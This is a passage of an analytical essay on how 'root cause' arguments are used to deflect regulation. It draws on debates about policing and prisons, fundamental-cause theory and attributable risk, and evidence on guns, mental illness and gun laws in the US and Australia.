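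A more serious version of the argument is that a different social system would eliminate poverty and inequality, and with them the crime that police exist to deter, so police would be unnecessary. This version doesn't depend on the belief that only root causes matter. But it works only if people can remove the root causes, and Monaghan argues that they can't.

Monaghan makes the case with imaginary communities of hobbits, who enjoy the same food, drink and pipeweed and are neither saints nor wholly selfish. If they live a mile apart, they have little to quarrel about. If they live close together, waste from one hobbit's pig-slaughtering runs into another's vegetable garden, and they need rules. When pipeweed is scarce, some will find it easier to steal a neighbor's than to dig up their own potatoes and grow more pipeweed. Quick, careless thinking can then turn an argument into violence. Monaghan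 cites the economist Jens Ludwig, who reports that Chicago police trace 70 to 80 percent of the city's homicides to arguments. People can't stop thinking quickly, and they have good reason to keep living close together, because density also brings trade, culture and progress.

Monaghan therefore prefers to speak of levers. A city can zone entertainment districts to reduce quarrels over noise, pay for welfare to reduce theft, and enforce the law as well. Some levers act on deeper causes and some on nearer ones, and it makes sense to choose among them by how much each achieves for its cost. Monaghan stresses that this is not an argument against social programs.

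This argument works better against total abolition than against more modest proposals. An activist who wants to halve a police budget could accept every step of it. Similarly, the maker of a product needs to claim only that reducing loneliness would leave too little harm to justify a rule, not that society can eliminate loneliness. Whether that claim is true depends on quantities, which the hobbit example doesn't provide.

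Root-cause analysis works well in factories. If cars leave an assembly line with bubbles in their paint, an engineer may find that heat from a nearby process is making the painting machines too hot. The manufacturer moves the machines and the bubbles stop. The engineer can trace the defect through a short chain of events and remove its cause. A city's crime rate has no such chain, and crime may cause some of the poverty that is blamed for it. Monaghan cites a study by Patrick Sharkey in which exposure to a homicide lowered children's reading scores by half a standard deviation or more. Violence may also drive away jobs. If so, preventing shootings directly is one way to reduce poverty, and it is a mistake for a government to wait until it has cured poverty.

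Both the left and the right use root-cause arguments. The abolitionists are on the left, while the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, traced violent crime in 1995 to the breakdown of marriage, family and community. After a mass shooting, conservatives usually name a deeper cause and liberals usually want to act on the nearer one. Anyone who finds a root-cause argument convincing can quickly check it by applying the same reasoning to a measure they like. Someone who would not give up policing because crime has roots in poverty shouldn't give up on gun laws merely because shootings have roots in mental illness, and the reverse is also true.

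### The "causal fallacy" and the prisons

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, attacked root-cause thinking about crime half a century before Monaghan. In a 1974 essay, he called the belief that a remedy is inadequate if it leaves the causes of a problem in place the "causal fallacy", according to City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute. His objection was partly practical. Governments have no systematic way to change family backgrounds or deep-seated attitudes, he wrote in a passage quoted in *Thinking About Crime*, Reason's 1976 review of his book of the same name. A program that tried would have to reach 95 people who were unlikely to become criminals in order to reach the five who might.

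Recent history seemed to support Wilson. The American economy boomed after the Second World War and welfare programs grew, but the violent crime rate rose from about 161 per 100,000 people in 1960 to just under 600 in 1980, according to City Journal.

Wilson preferred to reduce crime by imprisoning repeat offenders. Locking up a robber prevents robberies during the sentence, even if nobody knows why he robs. In an article adapted from the book, Wilson (1975) described a study of nearly 10,000 boys in Philadelphia. The 627 who had committed five or more offenses before they were 18 accounted for more than half of the group's recorded delinquency and about two-thirds of its violent crimes. Wilson also cited an estimate that serious crime in New York State would fall by two-thirds if everyone convicted of a serious offense spent three years in prison. He warned that the estimate rested on uncertain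 data, but thought crime would still fall a good deal even if it were too optimistic by a factor of two.

Wilson thought poor people deserved help whatever happened to crime. "The desire to reduce crime is the worst possible reason for reducing poverty," he wrote, because most poor people are not criminals. He wanted governments to make work more rewarding and crime less worthwhile at the same time.

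The criminologist Elliott Currie replied in *Crime and the Conservatives* (1985) that the United States was already among the most punitive developed countries. State and federal prisons held fewer than 200,000 people in 1970 and more than 450,000 by mid-1984, yet crime had surged again at the end of the 1970s. Wilson had compared this objection to arguing against hospitals because America already hospitalizes so many people. Currie answered that a country with so many patients should look into its sanitation and nutrition, or it will keep building hospitals forever.

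By the late 1990s crime was falling, and many people gave prisons the credit. Currie (1999), in *Reflections on Crime and Criminology at the Millenium*, argued that the country had hidden much of its crime problem behind prison walls. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that each imprisoned robber would have committed five reported robberies a year if free. When he added these to the actual reported robberies, the total rose by about 30 percent between 1985 and 1995, compared with 16 percent for reported robberies alone. The figure of five is a guess, and the added robberies had no victims because they never happened. But Currie's total is a reasonable way to test whether the underlying problem was improving, which recorded crime alone can't show.

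Some of Wilson's admirers came to share part of this criticism. In *Thinking About Punishment* (2014), the policy analyst Mark Kleiman, who called himself a disciple, wrote that Wilson and his followers had helped cheer on a "catastrophically bad choice" to expand the prison population, which reached five times its historical level. Kleiman thought the crime wave arguably justified the first doubling but not the later growth. According to Kleiman, Wilson himself came to see mass incarceration as a social problem as big as crime.

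Wilson was still right about the causal fallacy. A remedy can be useful without addressing root causes, but the case for prisons still needed its own evidence about benefits and costs. Both sides also relied on weak evidence from trends, citing the rise in crime as the country grew richer or the rise in crime during the prison boom. Neither trend shows how much crime there would have been if the country had stayed poorer or imprisoned fewer people.

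### When the deeper cause finds another path

*Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, by the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan (1995), provides the best theoretical support for root-cause arguments. It begins with Charles Kadushin's 1964 conclusion that poorer Americans were no longer more likely to fall ill than richer ones, because sanitation, immunization and rising living standards had dealt with most of the reasons for the difference. But the gap persisted, and for some outcomes it widened.

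The path from poverty to illness had changed. By the 1990s researchers were explaining the health gap between rich and poor by smoking, diet and exercise. Before the 1960s there was no evidence that poorer Americans smoked more than richer ones. The difference emerged when the dangers became known, because better-off people were more likely to quit and less likely to start. A list of every path from poverty to illness in 1950 would therefore have left out smoking, which was one of the most important paths by 1990.

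Link and Phelan call a social condition a fundamental cause if it determines people's access to resources (money, knowledge, power, prestige and social connections) that protect them against many different risks. People who have these resources can use them against whatever threatens their health at the time, so when a government blocks one path from poverty to disease, another opens. Phelan and Link (2015) later wrote that the mechanisms are "reliably replaced".

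The theory holds only if the deeper cause affects many outcomes by many paths, and new diseases, risks, knowledge or treatments keep appearing. Link and Phelan accept that if none appeared, each blocked path would permanently weaken the association between poverty and disease. The deeper cause must also involve resources that people can carry from one situation to another. Poverty fits this description well, and so does isolation, because social connections are one of the resources the theory lists. An addictive temperament fits much less well.

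Even when it holds, the theory explains the gap between groups rather than the total amount of harm. Suppose a disease kills 30 in every 10,000 poor people each year and 10 in every 10,000 rich people, and a product restriction halves both rates. The relative inequality is unchanged, because poor people are still three times as likely to die of the disease, but half as many people die. Link and Phelan themselves say that dealing with the nearer risks can improve public health. Their theory is a good objection to the promise that banning a product will end health inequality, but it gives little reason to doubt that a ban would reduce deaths.

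They also direct much of their criticism at advice to individuals, such as when officials told Americans to cook meat thoroughly and scrub their cutting boards to avoid dangerous bacteria. These precautions mattered because contaminated meat was reaching shops after the government had cut the number of inspectors and deregulated meat processing in the 1980s. Here, looking for the deeper cause leads towards stricter regulation of a product. Inspection at the plant protects even customers who have no time to read the advice. By the same logic, a rule that makes a product safer for everyone should widen inequalities less than a warning label that only some customers will act on.

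The theory does help root-cause arguments in one important way. Link and Phelan think a deeper remedy with a modest effect on many harms can be worth more than a measure with a strong effect on one. Raising poor families' incomes might reduce lung cancer less than a cigarette tax does, but it could also reduce heart disease, depression and infant deaths. A fair comparison of the two would count their effects on all these harms.

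### Shares that add up to more than 100 percent

The shares of a harm due to different causes can add up to more than 100%, so even if mental illness accounts for most gun violence, guns can account for most of it too. People often miss this because they treat blame as a fixed total to be divided. In a model that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published in 1976, harm occurs when several component causes come together that are jointly enough to produce it. *The causal pie model* explains the idea with a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one of the five is removed, the light goes out, so each is fully a cause of the light, and the lamp contains "500% causality".

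A disease usually has several such combinations. *Educational note* gives the example of heart attacks. The combination that causes one in a younger woman may include smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older man's may include neither. Some causes belong to every combination but cannot produce the disease alone. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of the tuberculosis bacterium, which acts with other components that may include alcohol and overcrowding.

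The following example applies this to a product, using invented numbers. In a population of 1,000,000 people, 10 percent are vulnerable because of some deeper cause. Half of the population uses the product, and vulnerable people are no more likely to use it than anyone else. The yearly rates of harm are as follows.

| Group | People | Harm per 10,000 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, use the product | 50,000 | 40 | 200 |
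| Vulnerable, don't use it | 50,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Not vulnerable, use the product | 450,000 | 2 | 90 |
| Not vulnerable, don't use it | 450,000 | 1 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 385 |

The attributable share of a cause is the fraction of harm that would disappear if that cause were removed and everything else stayed the same. Without the product, the 100,000 vulnerable people would have a rate of 10 per 10,000 and everyone else a rate of 1 per 10,000. That makes 100 cases plus 90, or 190, so 195 of the 385 cases would not happen, and the product's attributable share is 51 percent. Without the vulnerability, the 500,000 users would have a rate of 2 per 10,000 and the 500,000 non-users a rate of 1 per 10,000. That makes 150 cases, so 235 would not happen, and the vulnerability's attributable share is 61 percent.

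The shares add up to 112 percent because some cases need both causes, so either remedy would prevent them and they count towards both shares. Among every 10,000 vulnerable users there are 40 cases. One would happen anyway, vulnerability alone adds nine, the product alone adds one, and the other 29 happen only when both causes are present. Across 50,000 vulnerable users, that makes 145 cases that are counted twice. Removing both causes would prevent 285 cases, or 74 percent.

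The deeper cause therefore has the larger share in this example, but the product still accounts for half the harm. Subtracting 61 from 100 would wrongly limit the product's share to at most 39 percent. In real diseases, too, the shares for several exposures can total more than 100 percent, according to *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*. Subtracting is a common mistake. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* reports that because the major breast cancer risk factors have a share of about 25 percent, people have concluded that the other 75 percent has no known cause.

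A speaker could use accurate figures to make the product look minor. In the table, vulnerable people are about 17 times as likely to come to harm as other people, while users are about three times as likely as non-users. But the product's share of the harm is still nearly as large as vulnerability's, because half the population uses the product and only a tenth is vulnerable.

Substitution reduces the number of cases averted, but not necessarily to zero. If 40 percent of the 195 averted cases come back because people switch to something else, 117 are still averted, or 30 percent of all the harm. A deeper remedy would have to cure half of the vulnerable people to do as well. Some remedies might do that, but anyone who recommends a deeper remedy should be able to name one that would.

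The same numbers give the root-cause side some support. If a government eliminated the vulnerability, the product would cause only 50 cases a year instead of 195, and a rule that was justified before might no longer be. The table also supports narrower rules. Vulnerable users are one in ten users, but they account for 150 of the 195 cases that removing the product would avert. A rule that protected only them would not affect the other 450,000 users, provided someone could identify the vulnerable ones.

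All of this assumes that the rates in the table reflect cause and effect. In practice, researchers see only that users come to harm more often, and if some third factor explains that, the product's share may be small or zero. An attributable share also leaves out cases in which the product contributed but the person would have come to the same harm without it. This omission matters little when a government is deciding on a rule, but it can matter a great deal in court.

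### Signs of deflection

The clearest sign of deflection is a conclusion that goes further than its premise, as in "Problem gambling has many causes, so a limit on stakes is the wrong approach." Petticrew and colleagues found that many industries argue this way. The listener can ask what further claim would make the conclusion follow. It will usually be one of the stronger claims, such as that gamblers will simply switch to other games, and the listener can then ask for evidence of it.

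A list of causes that omits the speaker's own product is also suspicious. The shopkeeper by the park mentions jobs and personal responsibility as explanations for the fights, but not drink. A speaker who leaves the product out is assuming that it isn't a cause, which is the point in dispute. Including it doesn't guarantee candor, though, since British American Tobacco's 1992 list of the causes of cancer included smoking.

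The remedy also needs to be specific enough to test. "We need to address mental health" is not yet a proposal. It has no budget, agency or date, so nobody can compare it with a rule that has all three. A speaker who has voted against the deeper remedy, or cut its funding, invites the suspicion that they are raising it only to avoid a rule.

Some speakers demand much stronger proof that regulation works than that their alternative does. For example, they might want a randomized trial before accepting an age limit, but recommend a school assembly that has never been evaluated. A stricter standard for a ban can be fair because, unlike an assembly, a ban restricts everyone. But speakers should state the difference in standards openly and keep it proportionate, and the assembly still has to work if it is meant to replace the age limit.

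Supporters of regulation can fail the same tests, which was John Howard's worry about gun reform after the Bondi Beach shooting.

None of these signs shows that a causal claim is false, and neither does the speaker's motive or funding. A brewer who says that unemployment drives people to drink may be right. Putting a sound point to bad use doesn't refute it either. In Wilson's case, the growth of American prisons did not make the causal fallacy good reasoning. A claim's truth and its use can vary independently, as these invented examples about cigarettes show.

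| | Used to inform | Used to deflect |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | A health department finds that poorer people smoke more, opens clinics in poor districts and keeps the cigarette tax | A cigarette company points out that cancer has many causes, and concludes that the tax is pointless |
| Claim is false | A doctor sincerely believes that stress explains smokers' lung cancer, and publishes data that others can check | A company's lawyer tells a jury that stress explains it, and keeps back a study that found otherwise |

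The tobacco company's claim that cancer has many causes is the hardest of the four to answer, because it is correct and critics are tempted to dispute it. They do better to agree and ask how many people would stop smoking if the tax went up.

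## Comparing countries and laws: guns and mental illness

If a deeper cause explains a harm, places with more of the cause should have more of the harm. Suppose two schools serve the same lunch, and one has ten times as many pupils with stomach aches. The lunch may upset some stomachs in both schools, but it can't explain the difference between them.

The claim that American gun deaths are a mental health problem can be checked the same way, using figures for mental illness and gun deaths in countries about as rich as the United States.

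### The United States and other rich countries

*Fallacy of attributing the U.S. firearm mortality epidemic to mental health* (Bleyer, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares the United States with 40 other countries and territories that score high on an index of income, education and birth rates. Its international figures end in 2019.

| Measure, 2019 | United States against the 40 others |
|---|---|
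| All mental disorders | 5th highest of 41 |
| Schizophrenia | Highest |
| Depression | 2nd highest |
| Anxiety | 12th highest |
| Bipolar disorder | 32nd highest |
| All gun deaths | Highest, about 10 times the average |
| Gun homicide | Highest, about 19 times the average |
| Gun suicide | Highest, about 8 times the average |
| Suicide by other means | Lower than in 32 of the 40 |

Bleyer and colleagues conclude that mental illness is about as common in the United States as elsewhere, because none of the differences was statistically significant. This slightly overstates their case, since a country that ranks fifth overall and first for schizophrenia may well have somewhat more mental illness than most. But if mentally ill people were equally dangerous everywhere, mental illness would have to be about 19 times as common in the United States to explain the gap in gun homicide, which is impossible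 if even one person in ten is ill elsewhere.

Bleyer and colleagues also compared trends within the United States, but this evidence is weaker. Between 1990 and 2019, gun deaths tended to be lower when depression was more common (a correlation of −0.92). This doesn't show that depression prevents shootings, because two measures that rise or fall over the same decades often correlate by accident.

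Gun ownership does better on the check. The United States has more civilian guns than people. Canada has about 35 for every 100 people and Finland about 32, while Japan and the United Kingdom have fewer than five, according to Vision of Humanity. But the check is better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. The United States is also unusual among rich countries in its prisons, its health insurance and much else, and any of these differences would fit a comparison in which one country stands far apart from the rest.

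Comparing only gun homicides also exaggerates how much more often Americans kill each other, because killers elsewhere more often use other weapons. Australia had just under one homicide per 100,000 people in 2014, about a fifth of the American rate, and 32 of the victims died by gun, according to Fortune (2018). Roughly seven out of ten American homicides that year involved guns. The United States therefore had about 3.5 gun homicides and 1.5 other homicides per 100,000 people, while Australia had about 0.13 and 0.9. The American rate was more than 25 times Australia's for gun homicides but less than twice Australia's for other homicides. Gun homicides made up over four-fifths of the difference between the two countries' total rates, although some of those killers would have used a knife if they had not had a gun.

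Inequality is a better candidate than mental illness for explaining the remaining difference. Criminologists have repeatedly found more homicide in more unequal countries, and the United States is more unequal than most rich countries. Brazil and South Africa are more unequal still, and they have several times the American homicide rate with far fewer guns per person. But inequality should increase stabbings and beatings as well as shootings, so it can't by itself explain why the American excess is so concentrated in shootings. Inequality may lead people to attack each other more often, and guns make those attacks more likely to kill.

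Evidence from inside the United States fits that account. In *Association of Community Vulnerability and State Gun Laws With Firearm Deaths*, Kwon, Rice-Townsend and colleagues (2023) studied 5,813 young people aged 10 to 19 who died in gun assaults. Death rates rose step by step with the social vulnerability of the community, whatever the state's gun laws. They were also lower in states with restrictive laws. The study is cross-sectional, so other differences between states could explain part of the lower rates, but it doesn't support treating either poverty or guns as the single cause.

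Suicide follows another pattern. South Korea has almost no privately owned guns and a much higher suicide rate than the United States, so gun ownership doesn't determine how many people in a country kill themselves. But more than half of Americans who die by suicide use a gun, compared with an average of under 10 percent in the other rich countries. RAND (2026), a research organization that spent a decade reviewing studies of gun policy, reports that among American states, household gun ownership accounts statistically for 60 percent of the variation in suicide rates, more than any other factor it examined. Alaska and Colorado, however, have much higher rates than their gun ownership would predict.

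Bleyer and colleagues cite research that did not find more suicides by other means in states with many guns, as we would expect to see if people in those states were simply unhappier. Mentally ill Americans also seem no more likely than others to have access to a gun. In a national survey described in *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide*, 34 percent of people who had ever had a mental disorder had access to one, compared with 36 percent of those who had not.

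### How much violence mental illness accounts for

Mental illness could account for many American shootings even though it can't explain why America has more of them than other countries. The best-known estimate, that serious mental illness accounts for 4 percent of violence, comes from work by Jeffrey Swanson, a psychiatry researcher at Duke University who also led the review just mentioned.

Swanson and colleagues trace the figure to interviews with 10,024 adults in Baltimore, St. Louis and Los Angeles, published in 1990. About 2 percent of people without a mental or substance use disorder had been violent in the past year, compared with 7 percent of people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression but no drug or alcohol problem. After adjustment for other differences, having one of these illnesses roughly tripled the risk. The attributable share is still small because the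 group is small. If about one person in 50 belongs to it, a threefold risk produces a 4 percent share.

The estimate is sound, but it covers more than gun violence, since the interviewers counted pushing, hitting and throwing things as well as using a weapon. The 4 percent also leaves out people who have both a serious mental illness and an addiction, who are more often violent. A later national survey of 32,653 people found less violence overall but a similar pattern, with rates of 2.9 percent among people with serious mental illness alone and 0.8 percent among people with no disorder.

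Mental illness accounts for a much larger share of violence if it is defined more widely. Swanson and colleagues report attributable shares of 2 to 10 percent for psychoses, around 20 percent for personality disorders, and 20 to 25 percent for alcohol and drug use disorders, assuming that the disorders cause the violence. Someone who includes alcoholism and antisocial personality can fairly say that mental disorder contributes to a good deal of violence. But that person should then ask for alcohol treatment, and perhaps limits on alcohol sales, rather than more psychiatrists in schools.

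Psychosis is more strongly associated with homicide than with other violence. *Schizophrenia and Violence*, a systematic review, pooled five studies in which people with schizophrenia and other psychoses had committed 261 of 3,260 homicides, or 8 percent. About 0.3 percent of people with schizophrenia had killed someone, which is a small share but much higher than the 0.02 percent in the general population. The share of homicides committed by people with psychosis should be lower in countries like the United States, where people without psychosis kill more often.

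Mass shootings cause only around 1 percent of American gun deaths. Mental illness is probably more common among mass shooters than among other killers, but estimates vary with how researchers define both terms. Even if every mass shooter were ill, they would be hard to identify beforehand. Swanson and colleagues describe a study that followed 357 psychiatric emergency patients whom clinicians expected to be violent and a matched group whom clinicians did not expect to be violent. The predictions were only slightly more accurate than chance, and mass shootings are much rarer than the violence in that study.

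The mental health argument is strong for suicide. Swanson and colleagues report that mental disorders account for 47 to 74 percent of suicides. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* reports that guns killed 48,830 Americans in 2021 and that 53.9 percent of those deaths were suicides. If the same shares apply to suicides by gun, mental disorders contributed to about 12,000 to 19,000 of that year's gun deaths, or 25 to 40 percent of the total. Politicians who call gun deaths a mental health problem are therefore partly right, but they usually say so after mass shootings, where the claim is weaker.

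### Australia after 1996

Natural experiments leave less doubt than comparisons between countries, and Australia provides the best-known one for guns.

In April 1996 a man killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia then adopted the National Firearms Agreement, under which it banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, tightened licensing and bought back about 650,000 guns within a year. There is no reason to think mental illness or anger became much less common in that year, so if mental illness alone explained gun deaths, the agreement should have had no effect on them.

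Australia had 13 fatal mass shootings in the 18 years before the agreement and none in the two decades after it, according to research described by Macquarie University. But gun deaths were already falling, from 5 per 100,000 people in 1980 to 2.7 in 1995, according to InDaily's *Did government gun buybacks reduce the number of gun deaths in Australia?* (2017). If the rate had kept falling by the same percentage each year, it would have reached about 1.5 by 2010 with no new law. To credit the agreement, researchers therefore have to show that the decline sped up, or that it was faster than in a suitable comparison group.

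In *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"*, the Canadian emergency physician Langmann (2025) reviewed 11 Australian studies and found almost no evidence that the National Firearms Agreement reduced gun homicide. Two studies found that gun suicide fell faster after the agreement, but suicide by other means fell too, so a general improvement could be responsible. Langmann gives most weight to a 2018 study by Gilmour and colleagues, which compared gun deaths with a control series and found no measurable effect on homicide or suicide.

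Gilmour and colleagues still saw value in gun laws. They thought that broader legal changes in 1991 had probably done more to reduce gun deaths than the 1996 agreement, and they recommended that the United States adopt more comprehensive measures than Australia's agreement (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Some Australian states had also tightened their laws in the 1980s and early 1990s after shootings in Melbourne and Sydney (Australian Institute of Criminology, 2020). The earlier decline, which critics use as evidence against gun laws, may therefore be partly due to such laws, although it began before most of them.

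Langmann's table also omits a study by Bartos and colleagues that found an effect on homicide. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviews 17 studies that used synthetic control. In this method, researchers compare the place that changed its law with a weighted mix of other places whose trend closely matched it before the change, to see whether the two differ afterward. Bartos and colleagues applied it to Australia, using 28 other countries and data from 1967 to 2007. They found a significant fall in homicide after the buyback but none in suicide. Road deaths, which a gun law shouldn't affect, did not change.

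Ramchand and Saunders's *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia* finds the strongest evidence of an effect elsewhere, in gun suicides, mass shootings and the killing of women. Careful researchers disagree about which deaths fell, so the effect was probably modest or the data are too limited to show where it occurred.

The decline in mass shootings is harder to explain away. If they had continued at their earlier rate, Australia would have had about 14 more in the next two decades, and the chance of none would have been less than one in a million. Langmann objects that six of the 13 earlier attacks could have happened with any type of gun, and that five of the other seven involved types that the agreement did not ban. If only the remaining two count, the expected number falls to about two, and the chance of none rises to roughly one in nine. These calculations treat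 shootings as independent, although some shooters imitate others. Counting only two of the earlier attacks is probably too few, because stricter licensing could also have kept permitted guns away from some attackers. Langmann lists four mass shootings since the research that reported none, and the Bondi Beach attack came later.

Australians now own over four million licensed guns, about 25 percent more than before Port Arthur, according to SBS News. The population has grown by about half, so there are fewer guns per person. After Bondi the federal government promised another buyback, but by May 2026 Queensland and the Northern Territory were refusing to take part, The New Daily (2026) reported. If they keep refusing, researchers will have a comparison group of Australians outside the buyback, which they did not have in 1996.

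### Connecticut and Missouri

American states can also be compared. A permit-to-purchase law requires gun buyers to first get a license from an authority such as the local police, which checks the applicant's background. Connecticut introduced one in 1995, and Missouri repealed one in 2007. The following estimates come from the synthetic control studies that Degli Esposti and colleagues reviewed. Where there are two figures, they come from different research teams that used different years of data.

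| Change in the law | Gun homicide | Gun suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut introduces permits, 1995 | Down 28% or 40% | Down 15% or 33% |
| Missouri repeals permits, 2007 | Up 47% | Up 16% or 24% |

Deaths fell in Connecticut after it added a law and rose in Missouri after it dropped one, which a national crime wave or rise in despair would not explain. Mental illness could explain both results only if it had become rarer in Connecticut after 1995 and more common in Missouri after 2007, compared in each case with similar states.

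The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their directions. Researchers who used a simpler method for Connecticut also found a fall in gun homicide, but a smaller one. For suicide in Missouri, a second method did not reproduce the increase. The 47 percent figure comes from a study with data up to 2017, which includes the years after the 2014 unrest in Ferguson, when killings in nearby St. Louis rose for reasons that may have had little to do with permits. The research community is also small, and one academic was an author of seven of the 17 studies.

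Suicides by other means can help show whether a change in gun law explains a change in gun suicides. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws With Adolescent and Young Adult Suicides by Firearms* estimated that gun suicide among people aged 19 to 24 rose 22 percent after the repeal. But from 2006, the year before the repeal, suicide by other means was also more common among young adults in Missouri than in the comparison states, so something else may have been putting them at risk. The same study estimated a 32 percent increase in gun suicide among 14- to 18-year-olds after Missouri lowered the age for carrying a concealed gun. Suicide by other means rose by a similar amount, so the new age limit is a doubtful explanation.

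Background checks appear less effective when the law doesn't also require a permit. Studies of laws that extended checks in California, Maryland and Pennsylvania found no clear reduction in gun deaths, and studies of repeals in Indiana and Tennessee found no clear change. The researchers suspect that many people ignored the laws and officials rarely enforced them. So the failure of a particular rule doesn't show that the product it regulates plays no part in the harm.

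### Child deaths and strict states

In 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled in *McDonald v. Chicago* that the constitutional right to bear arms also limits state and local governments. Many states then loosened their gun laws and a few tightened them. Jeremy Faust, an emergency physician in Boston, and colleagues studied how gun deaths among children under 18 changed afterward and published the results in *JAMA Pediatrics* in June 2025.

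Researchers sorted states into three groups by how permissive their gun laws were, projected each group's 1999–2010 trend in pediatric firearm deaths forward, and compared the projection with actual deaths from 2011 to 2023. The 30 most permissive states had 6,029 more deaths than expected, or 67 percent more, according to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Find Thousands of Pediatric Firearm Deaths*. The middle group had 1,424 more than expected, as HealthDay (2025) reported. The eight strict states had 4,212 deaths, compared with a projected 4,267, according to a news report that a Salem resident, Judy Tannehill, sent to Oregon's legislature.

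Children's gun death rates rose significantly in 33 states, 31 of which had permissive gun laws, and fell significantly in four, all of which had strict laws, according to Scientific American's *New Map Shows How Gun Deaths of Children Have Increased in States*. The other two states with increases, Illinois and Connecticut, had strict laws. The Sandy Hook massacre accounted for Connecticut's increase.

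The study has a serious weakness in its dates. Faust, Chen and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in an earlier version, *The Effect of Firearm Laws on Pediatric Mortality in the United States*, that they used the 2010 ruling as the dividing line rather than the date of each law. Texas, for example, began to let people carry handguns without a permit in 2021, but the study counts excess deaths there from 2011. The Crime Prevention Research Center, whose work gun-rights supporters often cite, made a similar complaint, according to GunsAmerica's *CPRC Torches 'Flawed' JAMA Study Blaming Gun Laws for Kids' Deaths*, and it is right that laws changed during the study.

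The grouping of states is also imprecise. Faust and colleagues sorted the states by scores from three organizations that campaign for stricter gun laws, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* (2025). Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, warn that a high score may reflect a state's general willingness to regulate. These states may differ in other ways that affect how many children die, so comparing states by score can attribute differences in deaths to gun laws when they have other causes.

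Children's mental health could explain the result only if it had worsened after 2010 in permissive states but not in strict ones. Faust and colleagues wrote that there was "no reason to suspect" such a sudden change, in a passage quoted by Balls & Strikes. That is an assumption, but they also checked suicides and homicides that didn't involve guns and found no similar rise. This test is more convincing for suicide than for homicide. Many children who die in homicides without guns are very young and are killed by their caregivers, so their deaths are weak evidence about why teenagers shoot each other.

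Faust told the Center for Health Journalism that, as an academic, he would never claim causality but was "worried about a causal relationship". That seems about right. The study is weak evidence for any particular gun law but better evidence against the idea that children's mental health explains the difference between the states.

### What the reviews support

It is easy to cherry-pick single studies of gun laws, so reviews of many studies are more useful. RAND published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review in January 2026. It covers 18 types of policy and 207 studies, up from 67 studies in the first edition.

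RAND's highest rating is "supportive evidence". Rosanna Smart, a RAND economist, told Governing that this requires a relatively large number of studies with consistent and precise results. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows and Supports Laws* (2023) gave that rating to findings about three kinds of law. Child-access prevention laws, which make adults responsible for keeping guns away from children, reduce gun homicides and self-injuries among young people. "Stand-your-ground" laws, which let people use deadly force in self-defense without first trying to retreat, increase gun violence. So do "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to give a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets basic conditions. Bans on assault weapons, such as the one the Minnesota Senate passed in 2026, were not among the three.

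Child-access laws still have the strongest support in the 2026 edition, according to We Are The Mighty, a military news site. RAND is also more confident than before that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce both gun homicides and total homicides. The finding on total homicides is more useful because it accounts for people switching to other weapons. For most other individual laws, Murphy and Morral describe the evidence as weak or inconsistent. Williams, in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, objects that a foundation run by supporters of gun control pays for the review, but that doesn't make the ratings wrong.

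The best-supported effects are also fairly small. Connecticut Public (2020) reported an estimate by RAND researchers that states with the strictest combination of three types of law had 11 percent fewer gun deaths. Eleven percent of the 2021 total would be more than 5,000 people, although states that already have such laws would gain less. After an 11 percent drop, a country with ten times the gun deaths of its peers would still have about nine times as many. Rules about storing and carrying guns do little to change the number of guns in the country.

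### How these comparisons go wrong

A national average can hide large differences within a country. In one study cited in *Firearm Deaths among Youth in the United States, 2007–2016*, the highest state rate of gun deaths among young people was about six times the lowest. An average also can't show who is at risk. A country could have many guns and many suicides even if the people who killed themselves owned none of the guns, so studies of individuals and households are a necessary check. Bleyer and colleagues cite a study of more than 10,000 teenagers in which living in a home with a gun was associated with a three to four times higher risk of suicide.

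Governments also tend to pass several gun laws at once. Massachusetts made 23 changes to its gun laws in 1998, so researchers can't tell from a fall in gun suicide afterward which change helped. They can instead study the number of laws a state has, but that treats a rule about locking up guns as interchangeable with a rule about gun shows.

Rare events make these comparisons harder. If a state has 100 gun homicides in an ordinary year, chance alone will often move the count between about 80 and 120, so the effect of a law that prevents ten a year could go unnoticed for years. A study that finds no significant effect may therefore have missed a real one, which weakens Langmann's case about Australia. Noisy data can also exaggerate an effect, because only large estimates are then statistically significant, and some are large by luck. Murphy and Morral warn about both errors. The second is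 a reason to treat the 40 percent fall in Connecticut and the 47 percent rise in Missouri with caution.

The states used for comparison may not be independent either. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* (Liu, Siegel and Sen, 2022) found fewer gun deaths in states whose neighbors required permits to buy any gun. If a permit law also reduces deaths in the state next door, a study that compares the two states will underestimate the law's effect.

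### What the gun evidence does to the five claims

The evidence refutes the claim that guns play no part in the harm. Any single study has an alternative explanation, but the same alternative would have to explain the gap between countries, the pattern of suicide across states, and the opposite changes in Connecticut and Missouri. Mental illness can't explain all three, and neither can inequality alone.

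Whether guns do less harm than a deeper cause depends on the cause and the kind of death. Serious mental illness accounts for only a small share of homicides. Mental disorders may well account for a larger share of suicides than guns do. Inequality might also account for a larger share of homicides than guns do, and these studies can't rule that out.

These studies are less useful for judging whether people switch to other methods when guns are harder to get, because many of them counted only gun deaths. RAND's finding on permits and total homicide suggests that some killings would not have happened by other means. Whether the same is true of suicide requires separate evidence.

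Swanson estimates that curing all serious mental illness would reduce violence by only about 4 percent. There is a much stronger case for mental health care as a way to prevent suicide, and governments have good reasons to pay for it that are unrelated to guns.

The claim that someone else is responsible is one that no count of deaths can settle.

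## Changing the product while the people stay the same: gambling

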